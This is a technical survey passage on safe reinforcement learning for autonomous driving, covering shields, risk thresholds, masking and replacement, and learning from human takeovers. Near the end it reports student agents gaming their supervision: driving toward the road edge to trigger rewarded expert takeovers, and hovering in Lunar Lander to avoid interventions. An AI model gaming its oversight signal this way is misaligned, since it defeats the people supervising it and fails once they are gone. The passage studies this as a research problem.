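Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, the language the Munich researchers used for traffic law. The algorithm treats the task as a game in which the student picks an action and the environment responds in any way the model permits. The algorithm looks for the states from which the student can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield passes any action that keeps the student in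 those states and replaces any other action. If the student submits a ranked list of actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

The designer still has to list the unsafe states, but the algorithm works out where it becomes too late to avoid them.

However, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of shield blocks every action that could lead to a bad state, no matter how small the probability, and that may be most actions. Later shields therefore work with probabilities.

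### The risk of an action

The risk of an action is the chance of breaking the rule if the student takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it over the next $h$ steps, which in simplified notation gives

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}\mathcal{P}(s'|s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1),\qquad \text{risk}(s,h)=\min_a\,\text{risk}(s,a,h).$$

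An unsafe state has a risk of 1, and a safe state with no steps left has a risk of 0. The algorithm works backwards from these values. The designer can also leave the number of steps unlimited.

The designer then picks a threshold $\epsilon$. A *pre-shield* acts before the student chooses, and offers only actions with a risk of at most $\epsilon$. A *post-shield* lets the student choose, then replaces the action if its risk exceeds $\epsilon$. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield needs a fallback. Rieder and colleagues allow only the least risky action, but a designer could also specify a fixed response such as braking.

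### A corridor of ice

Suppose three tiles of ice, A, B and C, run from west to east, with the goal just east of C. Walls surround A and B, but C has water to the north and south. A move goes the intended way 80% of the time, as on Frozen Lake, and here it slips to each side 10% of the time. A student that bumps into a wall stays where it is.

Moving east from C reaches the goal 80% of the time and ends in the water 20%, so its risk is 0.2. Moving west from C also has a 20% chance of ending in the water, and otherwise leads to B. From B the student can head west, where a slip only bumps it into a wall, so B has a risk of 0, and so does A.

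Moving east from B reaches C 80% of the time, which gives a risk of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. Moving north from B usually hits the wall, but it reaches C 10% of the time, which gives a risk of $0.1\times0.2=0.02$.

| Tile | West | East | North or south |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows every action in A, blocks the move east from B, and finds no acceptable action in C. Rieder and colleagues would call A *safe*, B *critical*, C *dangerous* and the water *unsafe*.

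A designer who put triggers on the tiles next to the water would have put one on C. On Frozen Lake that was early enough, because the teacher could move the student back a step. A shield can only choose among the student's own actions, and in C even the best of those fails one time in five. The calculated shield therefore blocks a move from B, which isn't next to the water.

That move is also the only deliberate way to reach the goal, so the designer has to raise the threshold to at least 16% to let the student cross.

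### TempestPy

Until recently, researchers who wanted a shield had to connect specialised verification software to their training code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection. The user supplies a model, a rule such as "reach no unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then applies the shield at each step.

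They tested it on two small grids and averaged the results over five runs. In one grid, the student crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% led to high reward early in training and only a few falls. The unshielded student reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other grid, an opponent patrols the route to the goal. The shield had a threshold of zero and was built on the assumption that the opponent would always make the worst possible move. The shielded student quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

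In both experiments, a companion library generated the model automatically from the definition of the grid, so the model and the game matched exactly. Nobody can generate a model of a street that way. Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models "a formidable challenge". They say the user has to write the model in a specialised language that many reinforcement learning researchers don't know. To keep the model small, the user also has to include everything relevant to safety and nothing else, which again takes expertise.

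The user must also write a function that converts each observation into a state of the model. On a grid, this function can simply read off two coordinates. In a car, it must convert camera and radar data into something like "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left". The software in the Tempe crash kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and a shield relying on that output would have looked up the wrong state.

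A shield, like a hand-written trigger, does not protect against a danger that nobody included, such as the flooded underpass. But if a danger is in the model, the algorithm finds the ways it can arise, so the designer does not have to foresee them all. The designer does have to know how things move, and this partly replaces the 2021 note's requirement to know every failure mode.

### What the threshold guarantees

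A threshold of 5% limits the risk of each single action, so more than 5% of runs can still fail. In the corridor, a student in B can keep moving north, at a risk of 2% each time. Eventually it slips into C, where the fallback allows it to go east or west. If it always goes back west and starts again, it will at some point fall into the water, even though the shield worked as designed at every step.

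Heck and colleagues show that this is a general weakness of shields that evaluate each step separately. They then prove that no shield can keep the total risk within the limit without interfering with some acceptable policies.

A small example is enough for their proof. Suppose chance sends the student into one of two rooms with equal probability, and the rule tolerates failure in half of all runs. Each room has one fatal action and one harmless one. A student that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms, whether left or right, fails in half of its runs, so the shield should not intervene. To avoid intervening with either student, the shield must permit the fatal action in both rooms. But it then also permits a student that takes the fatal action in both and always fails, because a run through one room doesn't show what the student would have done in the other.

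A safe shield therefore has to interfere with some students that were within the limit. Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. One assumes the worst about everything the shield can't observe, and in their experiments it allowed the same actions as the original strict shield. Another uses records of earlier runs to gradually allow more actions while keeping the total risk within the limit. Its main weakness is that it can need many records.

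### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works and sorts them by how they handle an unsafe action. Suppose a student would choose to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, but anything above 0.5 is unsafe. *Masking* removes the options above 0.5 before the student chooses. *Replacement* substitutes a random safe action or a prepared one, such as braking. *Projection* applies the closest safe action, which is 0.5.

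Replacement requires the least from the designer, because one reliable safe action per state is enough. Masking requires checking many actions at every step, because a student with only one or two options can't learn which is best. Projection requires a definition of "closest" and safety limits in a form that a computer can optimise quickly, and moving obstacles are hard to express that way.

The survey also compares the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs of each. All the agents with safeguards stayed within the safety limits, while those without kept breaking them even after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and relied on its safeguard much less than the other two methods.

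The students did best when the researchers credited the result of a correction to the action the student had *proposed* and added a penalty for proposing it. With replacement, crediting the executed action instead made performance worse. This conflicts with Bista's advice to use the executed action, but the result is an average over five algorithms, some of which aren't designed to learn from actions they didn't choose.

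Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), compares a pre-shield with two post-shields in a game where a robot collects treasures on a grid while a child chases it. The shield must prevent a collision. The pre-shield is a form of masking, and the post-shields are forms of replacement. One post-shield picks the safe action that leads furthest from danger, and the other picks the safe action that would tolerate the longest delay in the robot's observations. The table shows averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps, with up-to-date observations and with observations three steps old.

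| Shield | Treasures, no delay | Interventions, no delay | Treasures, 3-step delay | Interventions, 3-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | 50.1 | 117.4 | 30.2 | 182.2 |
| Post-shield, distance from danger | 42.5 | 90.9 | 26.8 | 122.0 |
| Post-shield, tolerance of delay | 41.3 | 85.0 | 27.5 | 122.7 |

Masking achieved the highest reward here, though it also intervened the most. The two studies may disagree because they implemented masking differently. The robot chose from a short list of moves, so the shield could remove the unsafe ones. The drone's actions were continuous, and the mask had to restrict them to a box centred on the full range of actions, which can exclude many safe ones. The robot is probably the closer comparison for a car that chooses from a list of manoeuvres, as in the Aachen experiments.

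Observation delay matters more than the choice of method. When observations were three steps old, the robot collected about 40% fewer treasures under the pre-shield, because the shield had to allow for everywhere the child might have gone since.

### Why a city scene has too many states

A shield that stores a decision for every state grows quickly as the scene becomes more complicated. Rieder and colleagues computed shields for a car on a simulated motorway:

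| Motorway | Entries in the shield |
|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 |

Adding one lane and a variable speed made the shield about 650 times larger and raised the time to compute it from 0.1 to 50 seconds, because every new object multiplies the number of states. The algorithm itself isn't especially slow, since a Frozen Lake grid with 100 times as many tiles took about 100 times as long.

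Cano Córdoba's shield for two cars approaching a junction records each car's distance from the junction in 2-metre steps up to 100 metres, and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second up to 20. That makes $51\times21=1{,}071$ combinations per car, or about 1.1 million for two cars. A third car would bring the total to 1.2 billion and a fourth to 1.3 trillion, not counting pedestrians, traffic lights or the direction in which each car will turn.

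Even the two-car shield, which took 1.5 seconds to compute for up-to-date observations, took 167 seconds when it had to allow for observations 1.5 seconds old. It prevented every collision in the simulated tests, but the car occasionally reached states for which the shield had no safe action, because the model used rounded distances and speeds.

TempestPy has the same limitation. It handles each state separately, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small problems. They plan to use formulas that describe many states at once. Other methods calculate with whole regions of states, though only regions of certain shapes. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the amount of computation these methods need usually grows much more slowly as variables are added.

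A designer can also simplify the model. Krasowski and colleagues argue that a model with few variables can still represent a complicated machine if it includes enough uncertainty to cover everything the machine has been observed doing. The shield must then guard against all of that uncertainty, including combinations that never occur, so a simpler model generally makes the car drive more cautiously.

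Large shields are also hard to check, because nobody can read 232,216 entries and notice that one is wrong. Rieder and colleagues summarise them as *decision trees*, sequences of yes-or-no questions such as "is there a car in the next lane?" For the largest motorway shield, a tree with 57 nodes sorts the states by danger, and further trees averaging about 45 nodes show which actions are allowed. A designer could spot a bad rule in these trees, but not a danger missing from the model, because the trees come from the same model.

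### Computing risks only for nearby states

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes computing risks during the run, and only for states the student reaches. For a car at one junction, the shield doesn't need to compute the risks at every other junction in the city. While the student is moving towards its next decision, the shield works out how safe each of its options there will be. The designer doesn't have to build one enormous table of risks, and the method can cope with surroundings that change.

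But the calculation has to finish before the student needs the answer, and it must cover everything other road users might do. If five of them can each accelerate, brake or coast, there are $3^5=243$ combinations for one step and more than 14 million for three.

Looking only a short way ahead keeps this manageable but can miss a danger. In the corridor, a shield that looks one step ahead gives moving east from B a risk of zero, because the water is two steps away. A shield that looks two steps ahead finds the true risk of 16%. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes 2.2 seconds to stop on the dry road of the earlier example and about 14 seconds on the icy one, so looking three seconds ahead is enough only on the dry road.

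This changes how much of the city the shield has to process at once, but the designer still has to write the rule and a model of how cars and people move.

### A car model fitted to data

A program can also estimate part of the model from data. Cano Córdoba did this for a shield that protects pedestrians in a simulated car park, where a reinforcement learning agent steers a car along a planned path.

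The data came from a detailed simulation of a real type of car. For each of 11 speeds and 7 pedal positions, the simulation ran 100 short trials with slightly varied values and recorded how the car's speed changed. If a certain change occurred in 30 of the 100 trials, the model gave it a probability of 30%. Nobody had to write equations for the brakes or engine to build this model, although engineers had already built the simulation.

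A hundred trials are too few to estimate the probability of rare events well. A change that never appeared got a probability of zero, but by the $3/n$ rule its true probability could be as high as 3%. If the shield's threshold is 1%, that error could matter more than the threshold. Fitted models therefore don't give the absolute guarantees of the original shields unless their errors have a firm limit. Krasowski and colleagues describe an alternative that Fulton and Platzer tested on cruise control, in which the shield works with several candidate models and remains safe as long as one of them is always correct.

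The model of pedestrians in the car park was still written by hand. Each pedestrian moves at random, with a typical speed that is highest for children and lowest for elderly people. A pedestrian's movement at one moment has no effect on the next. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but considers it less of a problem at walking speeds.

To limit the number of states, he gave each nearby pedestrian a separate shield, and the car may take only actions that all the shields allow. Ten pedestrians need ten small calculations instead of one enormous one. Each shield always allows at least one action, because it compares every action with the best one available. But two shields may have no action in common, for example if the car must brake for one pedestrian and accelerate to avoid another. The method doesn't specify what to do then. This conflict never occurred in the experiments,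 where hard braking was usually safe because the car was moving slowly. It seems much more likely on a busy street with a lorry close behind.

Cano Córdoba compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds:

| Average over the run | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
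| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | n/a |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk, or abruptness of speed changes | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |

The shield kept about the same distance from pedestrians and gave a smoother ride. The results varied so much between arrangements that 20 of them are too few to show how large the improvement is. The shield also controlled only the pedals, so the car could not steer around anyone to avoid a collision.

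### Help from language models

The text used to train large language models covers more road situations than a designer could list, so researchers have tried to use these models to supply some of the missing knowledge. One use is drafting temporal-logic formulas for traffic rules. This saves writing, but someone still has to check the formulas, because a shield enforces whatever rule it is given. If a draft of the stop-sign rule left out the exception for working traffic lights, the car would stop at green lights. Finding this mistake takes the same knowledge of traffic and logic as writing the formula.

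Some driving systems use a language model for decisions and leave safety to a conventional component. In *LA-RL* (2025), a language model helps a reinforcement learning agent choose actions on a motorway. A separate planner then calculates the controls, using a mathematical model of the car's motion and explicit safety limits. The planner can relax those limits slightly to avoid being too cautious or finding no solution. *SanDRA* (2025) combines a language model's driving decisions with reachability analysis, which calculates the states a vehicle could reach. In both systems, the language model may reduce the work of describing good driving, but people still have to supply the model of motion and the definition of safety.

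Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, gave the language model a smaller role, using it to adjust the reward of an agent learning to drive on a motorway. Their models had up to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run locally. Even with explicit instructions to drive efficiently, the agents guided by language models were consistently too cautious, and how cautious depended heavily on the model. Anvar and colleagues also warn that language models can give inconsistent answers and be unstable in safety-critical situations for which they have had no specific examples.

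If a language model decided when to intervene, too much caution would make the teacher intervene in too many states, and inconsistent answers would make it miss some states that should trigger an intervention.

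## Learning when to intervene from human takeovers

A safety driver can decide when to take over without a written rule. If a program could learn from these takeovers, designers wouldn't have to list the failure modes or model how traffic moves. But a person has to watch the agent drive, recognise each danger as it develops and react in time.

### A classifier that copies a person's decisions

Saunders and colleagues tried this exchange in the same Atari experiments that showed the weakness of large penalties. A person watched every frame while a new agent played a slowed-down game, and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The computer stored each frame and proposed action, labeled as blocked or allowed.

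After 4.5 hours the person stopped, and the researchers trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier scores each proposed action and blocks any above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the designer can start with a very low threshold and raise it only until the student can learn the game. The classifier then blocked actions during another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

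The student caused no catastrophes in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where it was shooting its own defensive barriers. It learned to play both games well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the classifier cut deaths from about one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The student still died because it met kinds of death that the classifier did not recognise.

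Some of the errors came from human labeling mistakes. An earlier Road Runner classifier let through 0.002 deaths per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames. Retraining the classifier on the corrected labels cut the rate by a factor of 20.

The Pong classifier also worked for agents it hadn't been trained on. It blocked every catastrophe by agents with different networks and a different learning algorithm, and by one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A person therefore doesn't have to start again with each new agent, at least when the danger is as simple as a zone on the screen.

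### The cost of waiting for rare dangers

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time a person must spend watching:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophe the student attempts, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the student attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples:

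$$0.8\times166\times120=15{,}936\text{ seconds}\approx4.4\text{ hours}.$$

The student attempted catastrophes this often only because it was a beginner. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a student that was already this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8\times100{,}000\times120=9.6\text{ million seconds}\approx110\text{ days}$$

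of watching around the clock, all to teach a program to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

Making the student safer therefore increases the supervision time needed for each example. If a certain danger comes up once in 1,000 hours of driving and the classifier again needs 120 examples, somebody has to supervise 120,000 hours of driving, or about 60 years of full-time work. A hundred drivers in a hundred cars could finish in well under a year, but the total labour would be the same.

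Modern classifiers may need far fewer than 120 examples, and a driver waiting for one danger can collect examples of others. But even a classifier that learned from a single example would need someone to watch until that example occurred, unless it could generalise from a different danger. This is the main limit on learning from takeovers, because the dangers designers forget to list are often rare.

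Saunders and colleagues suggest using a student that explores aggressively at first, so that it tries many catastrophic actions while the person is still watching. That is reasonable in a game but would be dangerous in a real car. They also suggest letting the person rest while the student is far from danger or in a familiar situation. A program would then have to call the person back before every new kind of danger, which is close to the problem the person was supposed to solve.

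### A real car that learns to avoid takeovers

The student can also learn from takeovers without a classifier. In the 2018 experiment by Kendall and colleagues, a car with a single camera and a randomly initialised network learned to follow a lane within a few runs. Its reward was the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control.

The car learned to follow a lane in under 20 minutes, according to *Teaching a self driving car to follow a lane*, an article by NVIDIA, which made the car's computer. The team first tested learning algorithms in a simple simulator, then trained the car on a private road. NVIDIA quotes the developers as saying that the automation switched off as soon as the driver used the brake, throttle or steering, or pressed the emergency stop.

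A takeover ended the run, so the car could earn no more reward. Nobody therefore had to write a trigger or choose the size of a penalty. The car also gained nothing by standing still to avoid takeovers, because its reward depended on the distance it covered.

However, lane following on a private road has one main failure mode, leaving the lane, and a beginner does that all the time, so $\rho$ in the cost formula is very low. The experiment is good evidence that a student can learn from takeovers, but it doesn't address the rare dangers that make takeovers require so much human time.

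Later work also suggests that algorithms can learn the basics quickly. *Learning to Drive (L2D)* (2020), a paper on a driving benchmark, found that existing algorithms could learn to drive the benchmark's car from scratch in less than five minutes. The algorithms could also learn from sparse and noisy takeovers to drive faster than a human operator.

### A trained policy in the driving instructor's seat

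More complicated traffic requires more takeovers, so some researchers replace the person with a policy that can already drive. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, call their method EGPO. Its teacher compares each action of the student with what an expert policy would do. If $\mathcal{E}(a|s)$ is the probability that the expert would choose action $a$ in state $s$, the car carries out

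$$\hat a=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\mathcal{E}(a|s)\ge\eta\\ \text{an action chosen by the expert} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A higher $\eta$ makes the teacher stricter. Because steering and acceleration are continuous, $\mathcal{E}$ is strictly a probability density. The student learns with soft actor-critic, using both its own driving and the expert's. During a takeover, the algorithm raises its estimate of how good the expert's actions are and lowers it for the student's.

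The experiments used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. Each student trained for about 200,000 steps on 100 scenes, and the researchers then tested it without the expert on 50 new ones. The students reached their destination in 85% of runs, compared with 86% for the expert, and averaged 0.56 collisions per run, compared with the expert's 1.26. There were almost no collisions during training.

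Peng and colleagues also tried a hand-written trigger, the comparison most relevant to the 2021 note. The expert took over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the student's success rate fell to 57%. The researchers explain that it is hard to write rules that cover all dangerous situations. Their experiment supports this only weakly, since they tested one simple set of distance rules against a teacher that could consult a competent driver at every step, and more carefully designed rules might have done better.

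The expert in EGPO had itself learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, over a long training period, with penalties for collisions and extra penalties that the researchers designed for dangerous actions. EGPO spared the student these accidents, but the expert had already caused its own during training. Those accidents are harmless in a simulator, but training the expert this way on a real road would defeat the purpose of avoiding them.

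A proof in the paper links the student's safety to the expert's. If the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most $\epsilon$ in any state, the expected number of failures in training, with later ones counting for less, is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\right).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight on later failures shrinks, and $K_\eta$ measures how wide a range of actions the teacher accepts. With $\gamma=0.99$, as in the experiments, and $\eta=0.05$, the first two terms in the brackets alone give $2{,}100\,\epsilon$. To keep the bound under 0.01, the expert would have to act unsafely less than once in 210,000 steps. The expert in MetaDrive averaged more than one collision per run of at most 1,500 steps, so the proof doesn't explain the low collision count in training.

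### Real people at the wheel

In an appendix, Peng and colleagues describe a small trial in which a person replaced the expert policy on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the student succeeded in 90% of runs. The same group then developed Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), a method built around human teachers. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reports tests of HACO with people in MetaDrive. The person sat at a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over.

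HACO needs no reward function. The student looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\right].$$

$Q$ stands in for the missing reward. At each takeover, the algorithm raises $Q$ for what the person did and lowers it for what the student proposed, then spreads these values back to the situations that led to the takeover. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ favours varied behaviour, so the student explores whatever the person allows. $Q^{\text{int}}$ is the expected penalty for future takeovers.

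Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for about 8,300 of those steps. The table compares HACO with both versions of EGPO and with a student that learned alone from rewards and penalties. EGPO and HACO used different sets of scenes, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Who takes over | Training steps | Violations in training | Success in testing |
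|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Trained policy | 200,000 | Almost none | 85% |
| EGPO, trial on one map | A person | 15,000 | 6 | 90% |
| HACO | A person | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| Soft actor-critic with penalties | Nobody | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% |

HACO reached about the same success rate as the unsupervised student with roughly a ninetieth of the violations, which are collisions with vehicles or obstacles. It still had 30 violations in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, with a person watching the whole time. Its violation rate per step was only about a third lower than that of the unsupervised student's, although that student's average includes hundreds of thousands of steps after it had learned to drive. Much of the improvement therefore came from finishing training sooner, and the human teacher allowed many more failures than the hand-written triggers on Frozen Lake, which allowed none.

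Li and colleagues also trained a student for 10 minutes in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested it in another. After 8,000 training steps, it succeeded in 35% of runs, the same rate as an unsupervised student after 500,000 steps. It needed far less training, but neither student could drive reliably in the new town.

The students also picked up the person's habits. People tend to rescue a car by slowing it down, and the students drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions. When the person took over less often and drove for longer each time, the success rate dropped to about 40%, though this result comes from a single run.

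### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly try to learn more from each takeover. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) presents PVP, which needed less human driving than HACO and produced smoother control. Its student agents learned to drive in CARLA within 30 minutes. In the video game GTA V, PVP solved a driving task in 20,000 steps, of which a person supplied 1,200.

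*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports a higher task completion rate than HACO and fewer takeovers than PVP. In its MetaDrive tests, however, the human was replaced by a policy trained for 20 million steps, which reached the destination only about 80% of the time.

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) has some of the best simulated results. Its agent first learns from demonstrations, then tries to improve on them in a second stage. The agent reached an 83% success rate within 50,000 steps, or about an hour. It finished with an average of 0.16 violations per run and a return of 393, compared with 0.39 and 378 in the researchers' recordings of human driving. But training was less safe in the second stage, which caused about 140 violations, compared with 36 in the first.

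*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) claims better safety and less work for the operator than earlier methods that learn from humans, in MetaDrive and CARLA. Its method penalises violations and takeovers, and replays the riskiest moments more often when training the student policy.

The strongest evidence from a physical car is in *From Learning to Mastery*. At first the car drove almost at random, but it adapted even after pedestrians and cyclists were added, and by 80,000 steps it could complete its route without human help. However, it had met only the dangers that came up on that route during training. Robots that handle objects have progressed further. According to *ParkingWorld* (2026), one system that combines demonstrations with live human corrections achieves near-perfect performance on a range of real tasks.

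Other researchers use takeovers to improve a driving model after its initial training, as in *Learning from Mistakes* and *Improving While Deployed* (2026). This could help with the problem of rare dangers, because a person who already supervises a car for other reasons produces training data with little extra work. But such data can be unreliable. A driver might take over because of a pedestrian, or only because the car is about to miss a turning.

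### What a student can learn from a takeover

When a person takes over, the student can learn that something was going wrong and copy what the person did next. But a student that learns only from the person's actions may learn to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them, as Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. Many methods therefore also train the student to avoid takeovers.

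Pronovost and colleagues ask when a student can learn to drive well just by avoiding interventions. They use the simplest possible intervention, an emergency stop, which gives the student no information except that somebody stopped it. If a teacher stops the student whenever its action differs from an expert's, the student can avoid being stopped only by driving exactly like the expert. Another teacher might step in only for one bad action in one particular state, which the student can avoid in countless ways, most of them useless.

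The researchers call this difference *informativeness*. Let $\Pi_{\min}$ be the set of policies that cause the fewest interventions, and $R(\pi)$ the true reward that policy $\pi$ earns. In simplified notation, they measure

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\min}}R(\pi)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\min}}R(\pi).$$

Any student that avoids interventions does the task nearly as well as the best such student if the gap is small, but avoiding interventions isn't enough if the gap is large.

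The gap was large in Lunar Lander, the game in which CISR's teacher also watched for fast descents. A simulated teacher intervened when the craft descended too quickly near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that only tries to avoid interventions, learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so the teacher never intervened but the craft never landed.

A car could similarly avoid takeovers by staying parked, since that gives its safety driver little reason to intervene. Kendall's car avoided this problem because its reward depended on distance. EGPO's students avoided it even without a reward function, succeeding in 79% of runs, probably because the expert took over whenever the student did something the expert wouldn't. An ordinary safety driver, who steps in only for danger, provides much less information about how to drive.

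### A remedy that starts from an imperfect driver

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose is called RIFT. It starts with a policy $\pi_0$ that has learned something about the task, for example by imitating demonstrations, but still makes too many mistakes. RIFT then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right].$$

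Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the teacher intervenes, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from those of $\pi_0$, and $\omega$ is a small weight, 0.001 in Lunar Lander. The objective puts avoiding interventions first and, among the policies that do so, favors one that resembles $\pi_0$. A starting policy that attempts landings, even bad ones, is enough to keep RIFT from learning to hover forever.

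RIFT learned to land under the same teacher. It also did better than RLIF at making simulated bodies walk and run, and its advantage was greatest when interventions carried little information. The ideal solution to this objective provably never causes more interventions than $\pi_0$.

RIFT depends on what the starting policy knows. It barely changed the performance of a starting policy that had learned only from interventions and landed in almost half its runs. It also can't supply knowledge about a danger that is missing from both the starting policy and the interventions. When the teacher watched only the craft's horizontal movement, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground. The teacher's judgement had left out a failure mode, as a designer's list can.

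All these experiments used a simulated expert, so they don't show how RIFT would cope with the way people actually intervene.

### Takeovers that come too late

People need time to notice a danger and act, so the student may be doing something different by the time they take over. Suppose the student fails to brake for a cyclist, then starts braking just as the person takes over. If the algorithm penalises the student's action at the moment of takeover, the student learns not to brake.

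HACO deals with this by comparing what the student and the person were each doing. If $a_n$ is the student's action and $a_h$ the person's, both written as vectors of steering and acceleration, the cost of a takeover is

$$C=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}.$$

If the student accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, the vectors point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both brake in a straight line, the cost is 0, so a student that has already corrected itself receives no penalty for a late takeover. The formula doesn't include how hard each of them brakes, so the cost is also 0 for a student that brakes far too gently. HACO applies the cost only on the first step of each takeover.

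When Li and colleagues replaced the correction with a fixed cost of 1 per takeover, the student never moved from its starting point.

Pronovost and colleagues tested delay by making the simulated teacher intervene a fixed number of steps after it should have. The table shows how often the trained students succeeded without the teacher:

| Delay | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
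| 16 steps | 39% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 2% | 99% |

Even when the teacher ignored 99% of the steps on which it should have intervened, RIFT's students succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 20% for RLIF's. False alarms did more harm because they cut runs short. When a successful run had a 99% chance of a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

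These results concern what the student eventually learns. A takeover that comes 32 steps late may still teach the student something useful, but in a real car it could come after the crash, which no learning algorithm can make up for. Long hours of supervision make late reactions more likely, and the distracted operator in the Tempe crash is an extreme example of lapsed attention. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, say that the need for constant vigilance limits how long robots can train because of fatigue, delay and cost.

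### Students that come to rely on rescue

A student that can count on a good driver to take over may learn to cause takeovers. Peng and colleagues saw this when they removed EGPO's limit on interventions. The student learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, where the expert would take over and earn a high reward for both of them. In testing there was no expert, so the student drove off the road every time. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues removed HACO's penalty for takeovers.

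EGPO prevents this much as CISR does, by penalising interventions beyond a limit, here an average of 20 steps per run. It adjusts the penalty according to how large the excess is, how long it has lasted and whether it is growing. With a simpler adjustment, training became unstable and success fell from 85% to 67%. The designer therefore also has to choose the size and form of the penalty.

Limiting takeovers also doesn't make the student safe once the teacher is gone. The eventual-safety result for CISR gives a useful guarantee only when the average number of rescues per run is well below one, and EGPO's limit of 20 steps is far above that. Without their teachers, EGPO's students averaged 0.56 collisions per run and HACO's averaged 0.79, while the human driver in the HACO experiments averaged 0.16.

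## Learning triggers and recoveries from the agent's own data

Human takeovers teach an agent only while a person is watching, but other methods use the agent's own record of what went wrong. A program estimates from past runs how likely an action is to end badly, and intervenes when the estimate is too high. It may also learn how to steer the agent out of danger. Designers then don't have to write the triggers themselves, but the program needs examples of danger, most of which are failures.

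### Stopping before there is no way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together on simulated robots. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return the robot to its starting state. Before each forward action, the program estimates the reward the reset policy would earn afterwards. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this estimate is roughly the probability of a successful return. When it is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to reset the robot by hand.

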